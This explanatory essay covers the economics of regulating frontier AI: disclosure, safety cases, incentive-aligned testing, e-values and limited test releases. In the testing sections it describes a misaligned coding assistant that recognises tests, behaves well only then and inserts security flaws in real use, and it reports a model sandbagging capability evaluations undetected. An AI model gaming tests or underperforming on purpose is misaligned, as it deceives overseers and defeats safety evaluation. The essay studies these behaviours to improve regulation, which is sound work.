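The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument in 1981, about sellers who know the quality of their goods. It also works in the earlier example, where a model's safety s is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and the public wants a deployment scale equal to s. Suppose the developer can now prove s at no cost and always wants a wider release, and the regulator permits a scale equal to its best estimate of s.

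If every developer stayed silent, the regulator would estimate s at 0.5. A developer with s = 0.8 would do better to show its results, and so would every other developer above 0.5. The remaining silent developers then have an average s of 0.25, so those between 0.25 and 0.5 show theirs too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the developer of the least safe model has nothing to gain by showing its results. The regulator therefore learns much more from proof than from unverified claims, which revealed at most which of two ranges s fell in.

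Unravelling fails if the regulator doesn't know whether the developer has any results, as Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985. Suppose one developer in four has none. Developers with s below 1/3 can then stay silent, because the regulator can't distinguish them from developers without results. Half of the silent developers have no results and an average s of 0.5, while the other half have results below 1/3, with an average of 1/6. The regulator's best estimate for a silent developer is therefore 1/3, so no developer below 1/3 gains by disclosing its results. A developer that knows its model is as unsafe as possible still gets a third of a full release by staying silent.

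OpenAI says it was silent about the Medicare breach at first because it didn't know about it, and that it stayed silent for a time after finding out. Outsiders could not tell from its silence whether it knew. Requiring developers to register tests publicly before running them would make it harder to hide a bad result, but it would not have helped with a breach that nobody was testing for.

A developer can also choose not to test its model. Steven Shavell studied this choice in 1994 for sellers who can investigate their goods before a sale. Suppose developers must disclose any results they have but don't have to test, and the regulator allows an untested model a scale of 0.5. A developer that tests can also expect a scale of 0.5 on average but has to pay for the tests, so it has no reason to run them unless it would use the results to fix the model. If it could instead hide bad results and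 still get a scale of 0.33, testing would raise its expected scale from 0.33 to 0.56. A duty to disclose can therefore reduce testing if the law doesn't also require tests.

### Putting the burden of proof on the developer

The regulator can instead refuse permission until the developer has shown that its model is safe enough. Regulators of nuclear power, petrochemical plants and railways do this with a document called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe unless the argument shows otherwise. Neither a developer that hasn't tested its model nor one that is hiding bad results gets a permit, so the regulator doesn't have to tell them apart.

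In a safety case, the developer states an objective, argues that the system meets it, gives evidence for each step and specifies the conditions under which the argument holds. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for a model available to anyone online. The objective is to keep the chance of the model causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million per year. The developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause such an event, and supports this with capability tests, expert opinion and reports from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave. The argument includes a margin for a year of expected improvements in how people use the model and for some further training. Once the model goes beyond that margin, the developer has to prepare a new case. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only to illustrate the format and don't claim that such a case would be sound.

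Safety cases became popular because detailed design rules had not prevented a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Critics argued that companies were following the rules without asking whether the whole system was safe. Buhl and colleagues see similar reasons to prefer safety cases for frontier AI. Nobody knows which precise rules would make a model safe, rules go out of date quickly, and developers have more of the relevant expertise. There are also few enough developers that a regulator could review each case closely.

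The disadvantages come mostly from the review, which is expensive and relies on judgement. A persuasive but inadequate case may pass, and a regulator that depends on companies for its expertise may become too friendly with them. Critics of safety cases in other industries say the cases give false assurance. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

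The developer chooses the argument and the evidence. Because it bears the burden of proof, it must produce some tests, but it may leave out the unfavourable ones unless the reviewer can see a full record or a third-party auditor checks it. The regulator also has to decide how strong the evidence must be. Statisticians often accept a 5% chance of passing a bad product, which may be far too high if passing is very profitable.

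### How strict should the test be?

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, treat seeking approval as a bet that the applicant can take or decline. Their main example is a drug company, but the same numbers work equally well for an AI developer. Suppose a test costs $10 million. A safe product passes 80% of the time and an unsafe one 5% of the time. The developer knows whether its product is safe, but the regulator doesn't.

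Suppose a developer with an unsafe product has a 5% chance of approval and must spend 10 to apply. If approval is worth 100, the developer expects to win 5, so it doesn't apply. If approval is worth 1,000, it expects to win 50 and gains 40 on average by applying. If there are 20 unsafe products for every safe one and all of their developers now apply, about 56% of the approved products are unsafe. The test is the same in both cases, but the larger reward attracts applicants who know that their product is unsafe.

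The regulator can make bluffing unprofitable by tightening the test so that an unsafe product passes at most 1% of the time, by limiting the licence so that it is worth at most 200, or by charging a fee. In this table, the safe product has a 56% chance of passing the stricter test, assuming that test scores follow a bell curve.

| Rule | Unsafe developer's expected profit | Safe product's chance of passing | Safe developer's expected profit |
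|---|---|---|---|
| 5% pass rate, licence worth 1,000 | 40 | 80% | 790 |
| 1% pass rate, licence worth 1,000 | 0 | 56% | 550 |
| 5% pass rate, licence worth 200 | 0 | 80% | 150 |
| 5% pass rate, licence worth 1,000, fee of 40 | 0 | 80% | 750 |

At these values an unsafe developer just breaks even, so a cautious regulator would be slightly stricter. Bates and colleagues use a pass rate of 0.5% in their example, which gives an unsafe developer an expected loss of 5.

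All three changes keep the expected value of the licence to an unsafe developer at or below what it pays to apply. Bates and colleagues call a rule that does this incentive-aligned. They prove that these rules, and no others, have the best worst case for a regulator that has no idea how many developers are unsafe. If unsafe developers can expect to profit from applying, so many might apply that the public would be better off with no approvals at all. Otherwise, developers who know their product is unsafe don't apply, and the public loses nothing even if nearly every product is unsafe.

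A rule that never approves anything also meets the condition, so the regulator can't choose a good rule by looking only at the worst case. Bates and colleagues therefore add that if the public benefit of a good product rises in proportion to the value of its licence, the regulator should allow every licence that satisfies the condition. It doesn't have to list them, because each developer can propose a licence and the regulator can check the arithmetic. A developer that has a safe product and cares only about expected profit will propose an all-or-nothing test that unsafe products pass at a rate equal to the cost of the test divided by the value of approval. In the example this rate is 10/1,000, or 1%, so the developer would choose the stricter test over the smaller licence.

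They also apply the condition to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), assuming that the final trials cost $50 million. If the FDA requires two successful trials, a useless drug has a 0.0625% chance of approval. A company that knew its drug was useless would expect to lose money by applying if approval were worth $10 billion, but to gain about $13 million if it were worth $100 billion. If one success in two trials is enough, the chance rises to about 5%, and the company would expect to gain $444 million even if approval were worth only $10 billion. The FDA is usually stricter than that, but it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one.

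The condition doesn't include the size of the harm, which is odd for a safety regulator. If approval is worth only five times the cost of the test, a rule that passes 20% of unsafe products still satisfies the condition. This causes no harm in the model, because developers know whether their products are safe, and those with unsafe products don't apply. But a developer that is only 90% sure its product is unsafe would still apply under the 1% test, with an expected profit of 55. About 14% of the approved products from such developers would be unsafe. When harms are very large, the regulator needs a stricter test than the condition requires, to guard against developers who don't know whether their products are safe or are mistaken about it.

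### Letting the licence grow with the evidence

A pass mark treats a narrow pass and an outstanding result alike. The regulator can instead grant a more valuable licence for stronger evidence, using an e-value. This is a number calculated from the test results that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the product is unsafe, so a large e-value is evidence that the product is safe. If the regulator sets the licence's value at the cost of the test times the e-value, the developer of an unsafe product can expect a licence worth no more than the test cost, and so cannot expect to profit. Bates and colleagues show that every licence with this property, called an incentive-aligned licence, has this form.

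The simplest e-value is a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of a result if the product is safe divided by its chance if the product is unsafe. Suppose a test has three possible results and again costs 10:

| Result | Chance if unsafe | Chance if safe | E-value | Value of licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 80% | 8% | 0.1 | 1 |
| Fair | 19% | 38% | 2 | 20 |
| Excellent | 1% | 54% | 54 | 540 |

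An unsafe developer can expect a licence worth 0.8 + 3.8 + 5.4 = 10 exactly, so it gains nothing by applying. A safe developer can expect about 299. It would prefer to receive 1,000 for an excellent result and nothing otherwise, which would average 540, but it might accept the graded licence if it can't risk leaving with nothing. For an AI model, the licence could allow a set number of users, as long as the regulator knows roughly what each user is worth to the developer.

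The p-value, a more familiar measure of evidence, is the chance that an unsafe product would do at least this well. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, explain that the two measures are closely related and that neither is always better. E-values from successive studies can be multiplied, so 5 and 20 combine into 100, even if someone ran the later study only because the earlier one looked promising. P-values are difficult to combine in this situation because the earlier result may affect whether the later study exists.

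### What developers reveal by choosing a test

Bates and colleagues assume that the developer knows whether its product is good. More realistically, the developer has only an estimate, such as a 30% chance that the product is bad, and applying for approval reveals something about that estimate. Suppose approval is worth 100, the test still costs 10, and 5% of unsafe products and 80% of safe ones pass. A developer that cares only about expected profit then applies if it puts the chance that its product is unsafe below about 93%. If an added fee raises the total cost to 50, that limit falls to 40%. If approval is worth 1,000 and there is no added fee, every developer applies, so the regulator learns nothing from the application.

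*Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) extends this reasoning to uncertain rewards and risk-averse developers. Such a developer needs to be more confident before it pays for a test, so its application is stronger evidence of confidence. The regulator can use the developer's risk aversion to calculate an upper limit on the share of approved products that are bad.

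A regulator can learn more by offering a menu of tests. Suppose approval is worth 1,000 to a developer under either of the two tests in the earlier table. Choosing the lenient test over the strict one raises a safe product's chance of passing by 24 percentage points and an unsafe product's by only 4. A developer that sees a 20% chance that its product is unsafe would pay up to 200 more for the lenient test, while one that sees a 60% chance would pay up to 120 more. If the regulator charges an extra 150 for the lenient test, the more confident developer chooses it and the other chooses the strict one.

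A fee for wider release couldn't separate safe developers from risky ones because both earned the same from wider release. When a developer must pass a test to get the licence, its chance depends on how good its product really is, so developers who are confident in their product value the lenient test more than others do.

*Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) works out all menus of this kind. Each option combines a pass mark, a reward for passing and a cost of applying. The regulator wants to be stricter with products that are more likely to be bad, and it can design the menu so that each developer chooses the pass mark the regulator would set if it knew the developer's belief. It doesn't have to know how common each belief is. If it controls all three parts of every option, it can do this for any mixture of developers, at almost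 no extra cost compared with offering everyone the same option.

The extra cost can be that low only because developers gain almost nothing from choosing the right option, so any other motive could decide their choice. The fee that made a developer indifferent between a full and a limited release has the same weakness. A regulator that wants a reliable answer has to accept a higher cost.

Regulators also rarely control the reward for approval, because the market decides what approval is worth. Shi and colleagues show that the regulator can then offer a menu of tests and charge more for the more lenient ones, but this works only for developers with enough doubt about their own product. In one of their examples, the regulator wants at most 25% of approved products to be bad, and the test is weak. The menu can tell developers apart by their confidence only if they think their product has at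 least a 33% chance of being bad. For more confident developers, the right pass mark is already so lenient that relaxing it further helps bad products more than good ones, so confidence is no longer a reason to pay for leniency. With a more powerful test, the menu works only for developers who are even less confident.

The results assume that a product is either good or bad, that developers care only about expected profit, that the regulator knows how often each kind of product passes at each pass mark, and that developers can't alter the test results. The menu also doesn't correct for a developer's mistaken belief about its product, so an overconfident developer gets a lenient test.

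### When the developer decides when to stop testing

Developers rarely run only one test. Suppose a developer pays 10 once and can then run a fresh test every week, and an unsafe product has a 1% chance of passing each test. If the developer can stop at the first pass, an unsafe product has about a 39% chance of passing within 50 weeks, and applying becomes very profitable again.

*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) describes contracts that let permission to deploy depend on the developer's own evidence. The developer pays once to enter, collects data in rounds, and can adjust its approach or stop at any time. If the reward comes at the end, the contract deters every developer with an unsafe product exactly when the reward equals the entry cost times an e-process. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that averages at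 most 1 for an unsafe product, whatever rule the developer uses to decide when to stop. An unsafe product therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however long testing continues. If entry costs 10, the regulator can offer a licence worth 1,000 for reaching 100 without setting a deadline.

The regulator can also extend the licence in steps. The chance that an unsafe product ever reaches an evidence level a is at most 1/a, so a licence worth r at that level gives an unsafe developer at most r/a on average. With an entry cost of 10, the regulator could offer a licence worth 10 at level 4, another 50 at level 20 and another 500 at level 100. An unsafe developer can expect at most 2.5 + 2.5 + 5, or 10, from these steps, which is no more than it paid to enter. In this version, the developer keeps what it has earned even if later results are worse. That is reasonable for money, but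 an AI regulator would presumably want to withdraw permission after bad news.

Chugg and colleagues assume each additional round of testing is free. Real tests cost money, but that only makes bluffing less attractive. They also require all the evidence to concern the same product, which is a bigger limitation for AI. OpenAI, for example, sent SecureBio an updated variant of GPT-6.2 Astra during testing. Evidence about an earlier variant may be a poor guide to the model OpenAI eventually releases.

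### Testing is cheap compared with the value of a release

These methods come from settings like drug trials, where applying is expensive. For a frontier model, suppose testing costs $10 million and a full release is worth $10 billion. To make it unprofitable for a developer to submit a model it knows is unsafe, the test must pass such models at most 0.1% of the time. If the release is worth $100 billion, the limit is 0.01%, and no existing safety test has a track record that could demonstrate an error rate that low.

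Even $10 million may overstate what a developer would save by not applying, because frontier developers run many of these tests for their own purposes. Only that saving can discourage a developer from applying. Rerunning a set of test questions also costs little, so a developer could test several versions of a model and submit the one that happened to score best.

The regulator could deter unsafe developers by making applications more expensive. If an unsafe developer has a 5% chance of passing and a release is worth $10 billion, applying would have to cost $500 million in total. A deposit that is refunded if the model passes would cost safe developers less than a fee. With testing costs of $10 million and a deposit of $520 million, an unsafe developer would lose a little on average by applying. A safe developer with an 80% chance of passing would lose about $104 million of the deposit on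 average, compared with a fee of $490 million. Frontier developers might be able to afford this, but the regulator would need the legal power to keep the deposit and would have to know an unsafe developer's chance of passing.

### Test prompts are not a sample of real use

The pass rates in these models come from random sampling. In a drug trial, the patients are supposed to resemble the people who will later take the drug. If an AI model handles 1,000 test prompts without a failure, the regulator can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, but only for prompts drawn in the same way. But engineers write test prompts to cover the problems they can think of, while users do things nobody expected and attackers search for the few prompts that make the model fail and reuse them.

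The model may also behave differently during a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding assistant that may be inserting security flaws on purpose. The example starts with a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer did not intend. A simple safety case assumes that a misaligned assistant would insert a flaw in 1% of tasks. Its chance of completing 1,000 tests without inserting one would then be 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. By this reasoning, an assistant that passes is almost certainly safe.

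The calculation assumes that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in use. If a misaligned assistant would recognise every test and behave well in all of them, passing leaves the chance that the assistant is misaligned at 50%. If a misaligned assistant would recognise 99% of the tests and insert a flaw in 1% of the others, it would have about a 90% chance of passing all 1,000, and passing would lower the chance of misalignment only to about 47.5%.

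This also breaks the licence rule. On the original assumption, a perfect score has an e-value of about 23,000, so a developer that spent $1 million on tests could receive a licence worth $23 billion. But a misaligned assistant that recognises every test always gets a perfect score. For that kind of assistant, the number averages about 23,000, when an e-value must average at most 1. It therefore isn't an e-value, and the rule would give the largest licence to a model it was supposed to stop.

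Kovařík and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. Volkswagen's engineers installed that software deliberately, whereas an AI model might learn similar behaviour in training without its developer knowing. The contracts can deter a developer that knows its model is unsafe, but not one misled by its model's test results. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests makes this a practical concern, though recognising a test doesn't mean that a model will misbehave outside it. An evaluator can reduce the problem by making tests hard to distinguish from real use, because a model that can't tell them apart can't behave well only when tested.

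### Harms too rare or too large to appear in a test

Some dangers are too rare for any trial to measure. Buhl and colleagues use the example of a limit of a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. To show by observation alone, with 95% confidence, that the risk is within this limit, a regulator would need about 30 million years of use without such an event. It also can't run a trial that risks killing a thousand people.

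Developers therefore test whether the model has an ability that the disaster would require, such as planning the production of a pathogen. This can be a reasonable statistical test, because the evaluator can make many attempts and each one gives a result. A regulator could calculate an e-value against the hypothesis that the model has the ability. But the test depends on the model performing as well as it can, and OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra can sometimes underperform without detection when instructed to. The test also doesn't measure how many people would misuse the ability or how often they would succeed. The developer has to address those questions with arguments in the safety case, and the reviewer has to judge those arguments.

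The methods work better when the harm is common enough to count. To measure how often a model gives bad medical advice, an evaluator can draw conversations at random, have doctors grade them and put a firm upper bound on the error rate. But the evaluator can sample real conversations only once the model has users, which is one reason to start with a limited release.

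## What if the developer is more optimistic rather than better informed?

A developer that wants evidence from real use can begin with a small release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model. Guerreiro and colleagues describe it as a way to learn about the model's risks before a wider release. They recall that when they first presented their work on AI regulation, people often found it implausible that a company would hold back a product to learn about its risks.

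Most of the designs so far assume that the developer knows something the regulator doesn't. But before a release like this one, perhaps nobody knows how much harm the model will do, and the developer just expects less than the regulator does. Even the field's pioneers disagree, though they have presumably seen much the same evidence. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google to speak openly about the dangers of AI, while fellow Turing Award winners Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton think such fears are overblown.

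### A test period and a main period

Guerreiro and colleagues study one developer with a finished AI product. In a test period, the developer can offer the product to some people or to everyone. In the main period, it can release the product to everyone or withdraw it. People pay what the product is worth to them, and the harm to everyone else grows in proportion to the number of users. The developer bears at most the share of this harm that falls on one ordinary household.

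Nobody knows how large the harm is. The more people use the product in the test period, the more likely the release is to produce information about the harm, which everyone then sees. The developer's belief about the harm is private. The developer may agree with the regulator, be certain that the product does other people no harm, or hold a view somewhere in between. Neither side changes its mind just because the other disagrees.

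In a simplified example with invented numbers, a product is worth $100 per period to each user, and the developer collects all of that value. The product is either harmless or does $15,250 of harm to other people per user in each period. The regulator thinks there is a 40% chance that it is harmful, and the developer puts the chance at 10%. If the test period produces information, it reveals with certainty whether the product is harmful (in the paper, some doubt always remains). Both periods count equally.

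The regulator expects each user in the test period to cause $6,100 of harm and get $100 of value, a net loss of $6,000, so an immediate full release would be a very bad choice. But the regulator also believes there is a 60% chance that the product is harmless and would be worth $100 to each person in the main period. Learning whether it is harmless is therefore worth $60 per member of the population.

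### How large should the test be?

The regulator can find the best number of test users, µ, as follows.

1. One more test user causes an expected net loss of C, here $6,000.
2. The chance that the test produces information is (µ/κ)^α. Here κ is the number of users that makes information certain, and α is between 0 and 1, so early users add more than later ones. One more user raises the chance by (α/κ) × (κ/µ)^(1 − α).
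3. Information is worth B per head, here $60, and the population is N, so it is worth B × N in total.
4. At the best size, the expected gain from one more user equals the loss. If Λ is the benefit-cost ratio B/C, this gives µ = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α)). If the result is above κ, a test with κ users is enough.

In the example, Λ is 60/6,000, or 0.01. Suppose α is 0.5 and a test on 1% of the population is certain to produce information, so that N/κ is 100. Then αΛN/κ is 0.5 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.5. Its square is 0.25, so the regulator wants to test the product on a quarter of κ, or 0.25% of the population.

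In a country of 100 million people, that is 250,000 users. The test has an expected net cost of $1.5 billion and a 50% chance of producing information worth $6 billion. If the test produces no information, the regulator still expects a full release to do more harm than good and forbids it. A harmless product therefore has a 50% chance of never reaching the public. A real regulator would probably order another test, but the theory has only two periods.

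The size of the test the regulator would want depends heavily on its own estimate of the danger. If it put the chance of harm at 30% instead of 40%, it would want to test on 0.61% of the population, more than twice as many people.

### Why taxes lead to the wrong test

Without a rule, a developer that bears none of the harm sells to everyone from the start and keeps selling even if the product turns out to be harmful. Economists would normally suggest a tax equal to the harm, which the regulator can charge in advance or after the harm happens.

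A tax on realised harm works like liability for all damage. If the developer also saw a 40% chance of harm, it would face the same expected costs and benefits as the public and would choose the 0.25% test without being required to. But this developer sees a 10% chance, so it expects to pay only $1,525 per user and tests the product on 1% of the population, four times as many people as the regulator wants. A developer that saw a 0.5% chance would expect to pay about $76 per user, less than the $100 it earns, so it would release the product to everyone at once and owe the tax only after any harm had occurred.

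The regulator could instead charge $6,100 in advance for each test user, based on its own estimate of the harm. The developer's optimism then no longer reduces the tax it expects to pay, and each test user costs it a net $6,000. But the developer still overestimates the chance that the test will clear the product if it produces information, putting it at 90%, so it values that information at $90 per head instead of $60. Its benefit-cost ratio is 0.015, αΛN/κ is 0.75, and the square of that is about 0.56, so it tests on 0.56% of the population.

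The regulator would have to charge this developer $9,100 per test user to get it to reduce testing to 0.25% of the population. At that rate, a developer that agreed with the regulator about the risk would test on only 0.11%. The right tax therefore depends on what the developer believes, but if the regulator asks, every developer will pretend to be pessimistic to get the lower rate. Guerreiro and colleagues show that the best single rate is a compromise across developers and generally doesn't achieve the best outcome.

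The problem arises only in the test period. In the main period, the regulator can set the tax at zero if it wants the product released, or take all the revenue if it doesn't, and every developer will respond the same way.

### Limiting the test, then deciding

Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator limit the number of users in the test period, then approve or withdraw the product based on the evidence. In the example, it would set the limit at 0.25% of the population. Every developer would want to exceed it, even one that agrees with the regulator about the risk, because other people bear the harm. They would therefore all release to exactly the limit, so the regulator doesn't need to know what any of them believes. To decide whether to approve or withdraw the product, it needs only the public test result and its own view of the remaining risk.

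With the earlier cap, the regulator hoped that developers below it would use what they knew. Here the cap leaves the developer no useful choice, but nothing is lost, because the developer has no information to contribute.

| Rule | Share of population in test period | Chance of information | Expected gain per head, by the regulator's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100% | 100% | −$12,000 |
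| Tax on realised harm | 1% | 100% | $0 |
| Tax on expected harm | 0.56% | 75% | $11.25 |
| Limit, then approval or withdrawal | 0.25% | 50% | $15 |

With these numbers, the tax on expected harm achieves three-quarters of what the limit does, so it is a reasonable second choice. But it requires a developer that earns $100 per test user to pay $6,100. If the tax can't exceed revenue, the developer tests on too many people even when it shares the regulator's beliefs, whereas the limit works as before.

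The result also concerns taxes at a fixed rate per user. In an appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues construct a tax that takes all the developer's revenue, and more than that in the test period, unless the developer sells to exactly the right number of users. That tax also reaches the best outcome, but it is in effect a limit on the number of users, enforced by a financial penalty.

The limit achieves the first best only under the regulator's beliefs. If the developer is right that the chance of harm is 10%, the 0.25% test is worth about $41 per person, while the 1% test would have been worth $76. An overly fearful regulator would impose this loss on everyone while believing it had chosen the best limit.

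The theory also assumes that no developer is more worried than the regulator. OpenAI may have been more worried when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A limit can't make a cautious developer run a test as large as the regulator wants.

Guerreiro and colleagues extend the analysis to products that harm their own users in ways the users overlook. They cite experimental evidence that people who rely on language models for writing may neglect the long-run effects on their memory. Users who ignore such harm pay more for the product, which gives the developer an even stronger reason to release it widely. The limit and approval still give the best outcome.

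### How the conclusion changed between versions

The December 2023 version of Guerreiro and colleagues' paper did not reach this conclusion. It assumed that developers and regulators had the same beliefs. In its model, the developer also chose how novel to make its algorithm, and more novel algorithms were more useful but had more uncertain effects. A test on a tiny group revealed the harm completely.

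Under those assumptions, testing followed by approval was not enough. The regulator could keep the worst algorithms off the market, but the developer still cared less than the public about the remaining harm, so it made its algorithm too novel. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommended mandatory testing combined with liability. Once a test has revealed the harm, liability limited to the developer's revenue is enough to make the developer withdraw a harmful product. The developer then has the right incentive when it decides what to build. The only waste is testing products that were safe enough to release immediately, which matters little if the test is short.

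The September 2024 version let the developer and the regulator hold different beliefs, and assumed that tests leave some doubt. Optimistic developers underestimate what they will owe, so Guerreiro and colleagues turned from liability to testing and approval. They called this policy second best because developers might still build products that were too risky. In principle, the regulator could refuse every algorithm with the wrong degree of novelty, but it would want to approve a beneficial one once a developer had built it.

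In March 2025, Guerreiro and colleagues dropped the choice of novelty and started with an algorithm the developer had already designed. They also made the chance of learning something depend on the number of test users. With these changes, testing and approval reached the first best, and the May 2026 version keeps that result.

The policy became first best mainly because the paper dropped the decision that the policy couldn't control. The result therefore covers what to do with a model that already exists, but not how to influence which models companies build next or how to prevent harm during training.

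Bringing back the 2023 recommendation would help only partly. A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to build safer products, but that reason is weaker the more optimistic the developer is.

### What if the developer does know more?

The test proposed by Guerreiro and colleagues produces public information that neither side had before. They write that the central problem in their setting is "not how to extract hidden information from an informed developer". Taxes on realised harm perform well if developers know much more than regulators, disagree with them only a little and can be made to pay for damage.

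In the example, suppose the developer knows whether its product is harmful and is liable for all the harm. It would release a harmless product to everyone immediately and withhold a harmful one. Given the regulator's beliefs, liability is then worth $120 per head, because there is a 60% chance of gaining $100 in each of two periods. The limit, followed by approval or withdrawal, is worth only $15, because it wastes most of the test period and has an even chance of permanently blocking a harmless product. But liability works this well only if the developer can pay, which it may be unable to do after a rare disaster.

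The regulator cannot tell a developer that knows its model is safe from one that is merely optimistic, because both confidently ask for a wide release. Under the limit, the regulator disregards both requests. This is right when the developer is merely optimistic, but it loses the benefits of a wider release when the developer has good evidence. The regulator could reduce that loss by adjusting its own estimate when the developer submits test results that outsiders can verify.

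The test can also give an information advantage to a developer that started out knowing no more than the regulator. The theory assumes that everyone sees the result, but a company that runs a restricted release controls the logs and receives the incident reports. After Project Glasswing, Anthropic may know more about Mythos than any government does. A regulator that wants to use such a release as its test would need access to the data as they come in.

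### Limits that adapt to what the regulator learns

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study a developer that learns privately over time. The developer starts with the same belief as the regulator but always wants to develop or deploy the technology at least as far as the regulator does, for instance because other people bear part of the harm. The regulator doesn't know what the developer might learn, how quickly, or whether it will learn anything, so it looks for the rule with the best guaranteed result whatever the developer learns.

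Under that rule, the developer pays a fixed fee to start, pays nothing more to go further, and cannot go past a hard limit. The fee raises money without affecting later decisions. Below the limit, the developer can still respond to bad news. If the news is bad enough for the developer to stop, the more cautious regulator would want it to stop too.

The limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, where the developer is confident enough to continue but a regulator with the same information would want it to stop. Suppose the public and the developer each gain 1 from expanding a release if the technology is safe, but the public loses 20 and the developer loses 4 if it is unsafe. The developer will continue if it thinks the chance that the technology is unsafe is below 20%, but the regulator would continue only if it thought the chance was below about 5%. If months without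 an accident lower the developer's estimate from 15% to 10%, it keeps expanding, although a regulator with the same information would have wanted it to stop the whole time.

A tax that rises steadily with the scale of development doesn't prevent this. In the worst case, the developer gets no bad news and stays just willing to pay the tax and continue. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the public's loss can then be unbounded. They think this pattern is natural for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, such as one that could cause a pandemic, because each month without harm makes the technology look safer.

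Under the best rule, a regulator that is also learning raises or lowers the limit as its own belief changes, and ignores what the developer says it has learned. Evidence that the regulator had checked could justify allowing more users for Mythos, but Anthropic's growing confidence in it would not. A regulator with more expertise can therefore relax its limits sooner when a technology is safe.

Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the developer learns in private, while Guerreiro and colleagues assume that it sees only public results. Both papers arrive at hard limits despite these different assumptions, so together they make a stronger case for a limit than either does alone.

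### Sandboxes in practice

Both papers compare their limits to regulatory sandboxes, which are limited, supervised releases meant to reveal harms before a wider release. Britain's financial regulator pioneered them in the mid-2010s. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 70 jurisdictions had adopted them by the early 2020s. Regulators in the United States and Germany have run similar schemes for self-driving cars.

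Guerreiro and colleagues say that the European Union's emphasis on bans and sandboxes closely mirrors their policy, but the EU's sandboxes are rather different from the ones they propose. Buscemi and colleagues explain that joining a sandbox under the EU's AI Act is voluntary and that the authorities offer guidance instead of formal approval. The company remains liable for any harm and gets a report it can use as supporting evidence in later audits.

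Temporary relief from some rules gave companies a reason to join the British sandbox. A frontier developer that is free to release its model to everyone has no such reason to voluntarily limit the release to 0.25% of the population. Voluntary sandboxes may help a start-up understand the law, but they won't restrain an optimistic developer.

### Do taxes or staged access work better?

Gans's *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* is more favourable to taxes and liability. He studies two competing lines of technology whose harms are uncertain, and finds that liability after harm outperforms advance restrictions in many scenarios. Guerreiro and colleagues report that in his analysis a tax charged in advance also achieves the first best, provided the regulator can set it freely. They attribute their own contrary result to differing beliefs that the regulator can't observe.

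In the worked example, the result depends on the developer's optimism. If the developer also saw a 40% chance of harm, either tax would lead it to choose the 0.25% test. A regulator might try to infer the developer's belief from its executives' public statements, but they would speak more carefully once the company's tax bill depended on what they said.

The two papers also concern different decisions. Gans asks which technology companies will pursue, and a tax can steer them towards the less harmful one, whereas the limit on test users applies to a product that already exists. A regulator could reasonably use taxes or liability to influence what companies build and the limit on test users to control how they release it.

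Besides producing information, a restricted release of an AI model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities can let early users repair their systems before attackers get the same tool. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs what it finds, while the attacker needs only one flaw to break in. With early access, the bank has time to make repairs, and liability for harm gives it a reason to use that time well.

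Making the bank fully liable isn't always best. An attacker that expects the bank to repair its software will hurry to attack first, so extra spending on defence may cost more than the harm it prevents. A longer period of exclusive access makes stronger liability more useful, because the bank can repair its software before the attacker gets the model. In the main case Gans considers, where the bank starts with few flaws, full liability is best if the period is long enough. But delay also keeps the model from everyone else who could benefit. If wider access is valuable enough, the regulator should choose a shorter period with partial liability.

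Depending on these costs and benefits, it may be best to withhold the model, release it in stages or release it immediately. As AI makes both sides better at finding flaws, staged release is best in more cases, though the period of exclusive access need not get longer.

If the early users of Mythos were mainly repairing their own software, this describes Project Glasswing better than a test on a sample of the population does. The regulator would then have to judge both how quickly defenders can repair their systems and how quickly evidence about the model's risks arrives, and these could easily imply different dates.

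### Releases that can't be undone and harms that appear late

Testing on a few users makes sense only if the regulator can act on the result. Guerreiro and colleagues treat a release that can't be reversed as a special case in which the main period has no weight. The regulator should then simply allow products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbid the rest. In the worked example, it would forbid the product even though it thinks the product is probably harmless. This applies most clearly to a developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, because the developer can't recall the copies.

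A test may also be only partly reversible, because test users may keep their copies after the regulator withdraws the product. If they all do, each causes expected harm in both periods, which roughly doubles the test's expected harm. The benefit-cost ratio falls to about 0.005, and the best test shrinks from 0.25% to about 0.06% of the population.

Other economists disagree about whether to speed up or delay adoption in such cases, partly because they make different assumptions about how people learn about harms. Guerreiro and colleagues cite earlier work by Gans in which people learn by using the technology, so faster adoption can be worthwhile if it is reversible. They contrast it with work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which evidence about a possible disaster arrives over time whether or not anyone uses the technology, which is a reason to wait. A restricted release of a frontier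 model probably involves both kinds of learning.

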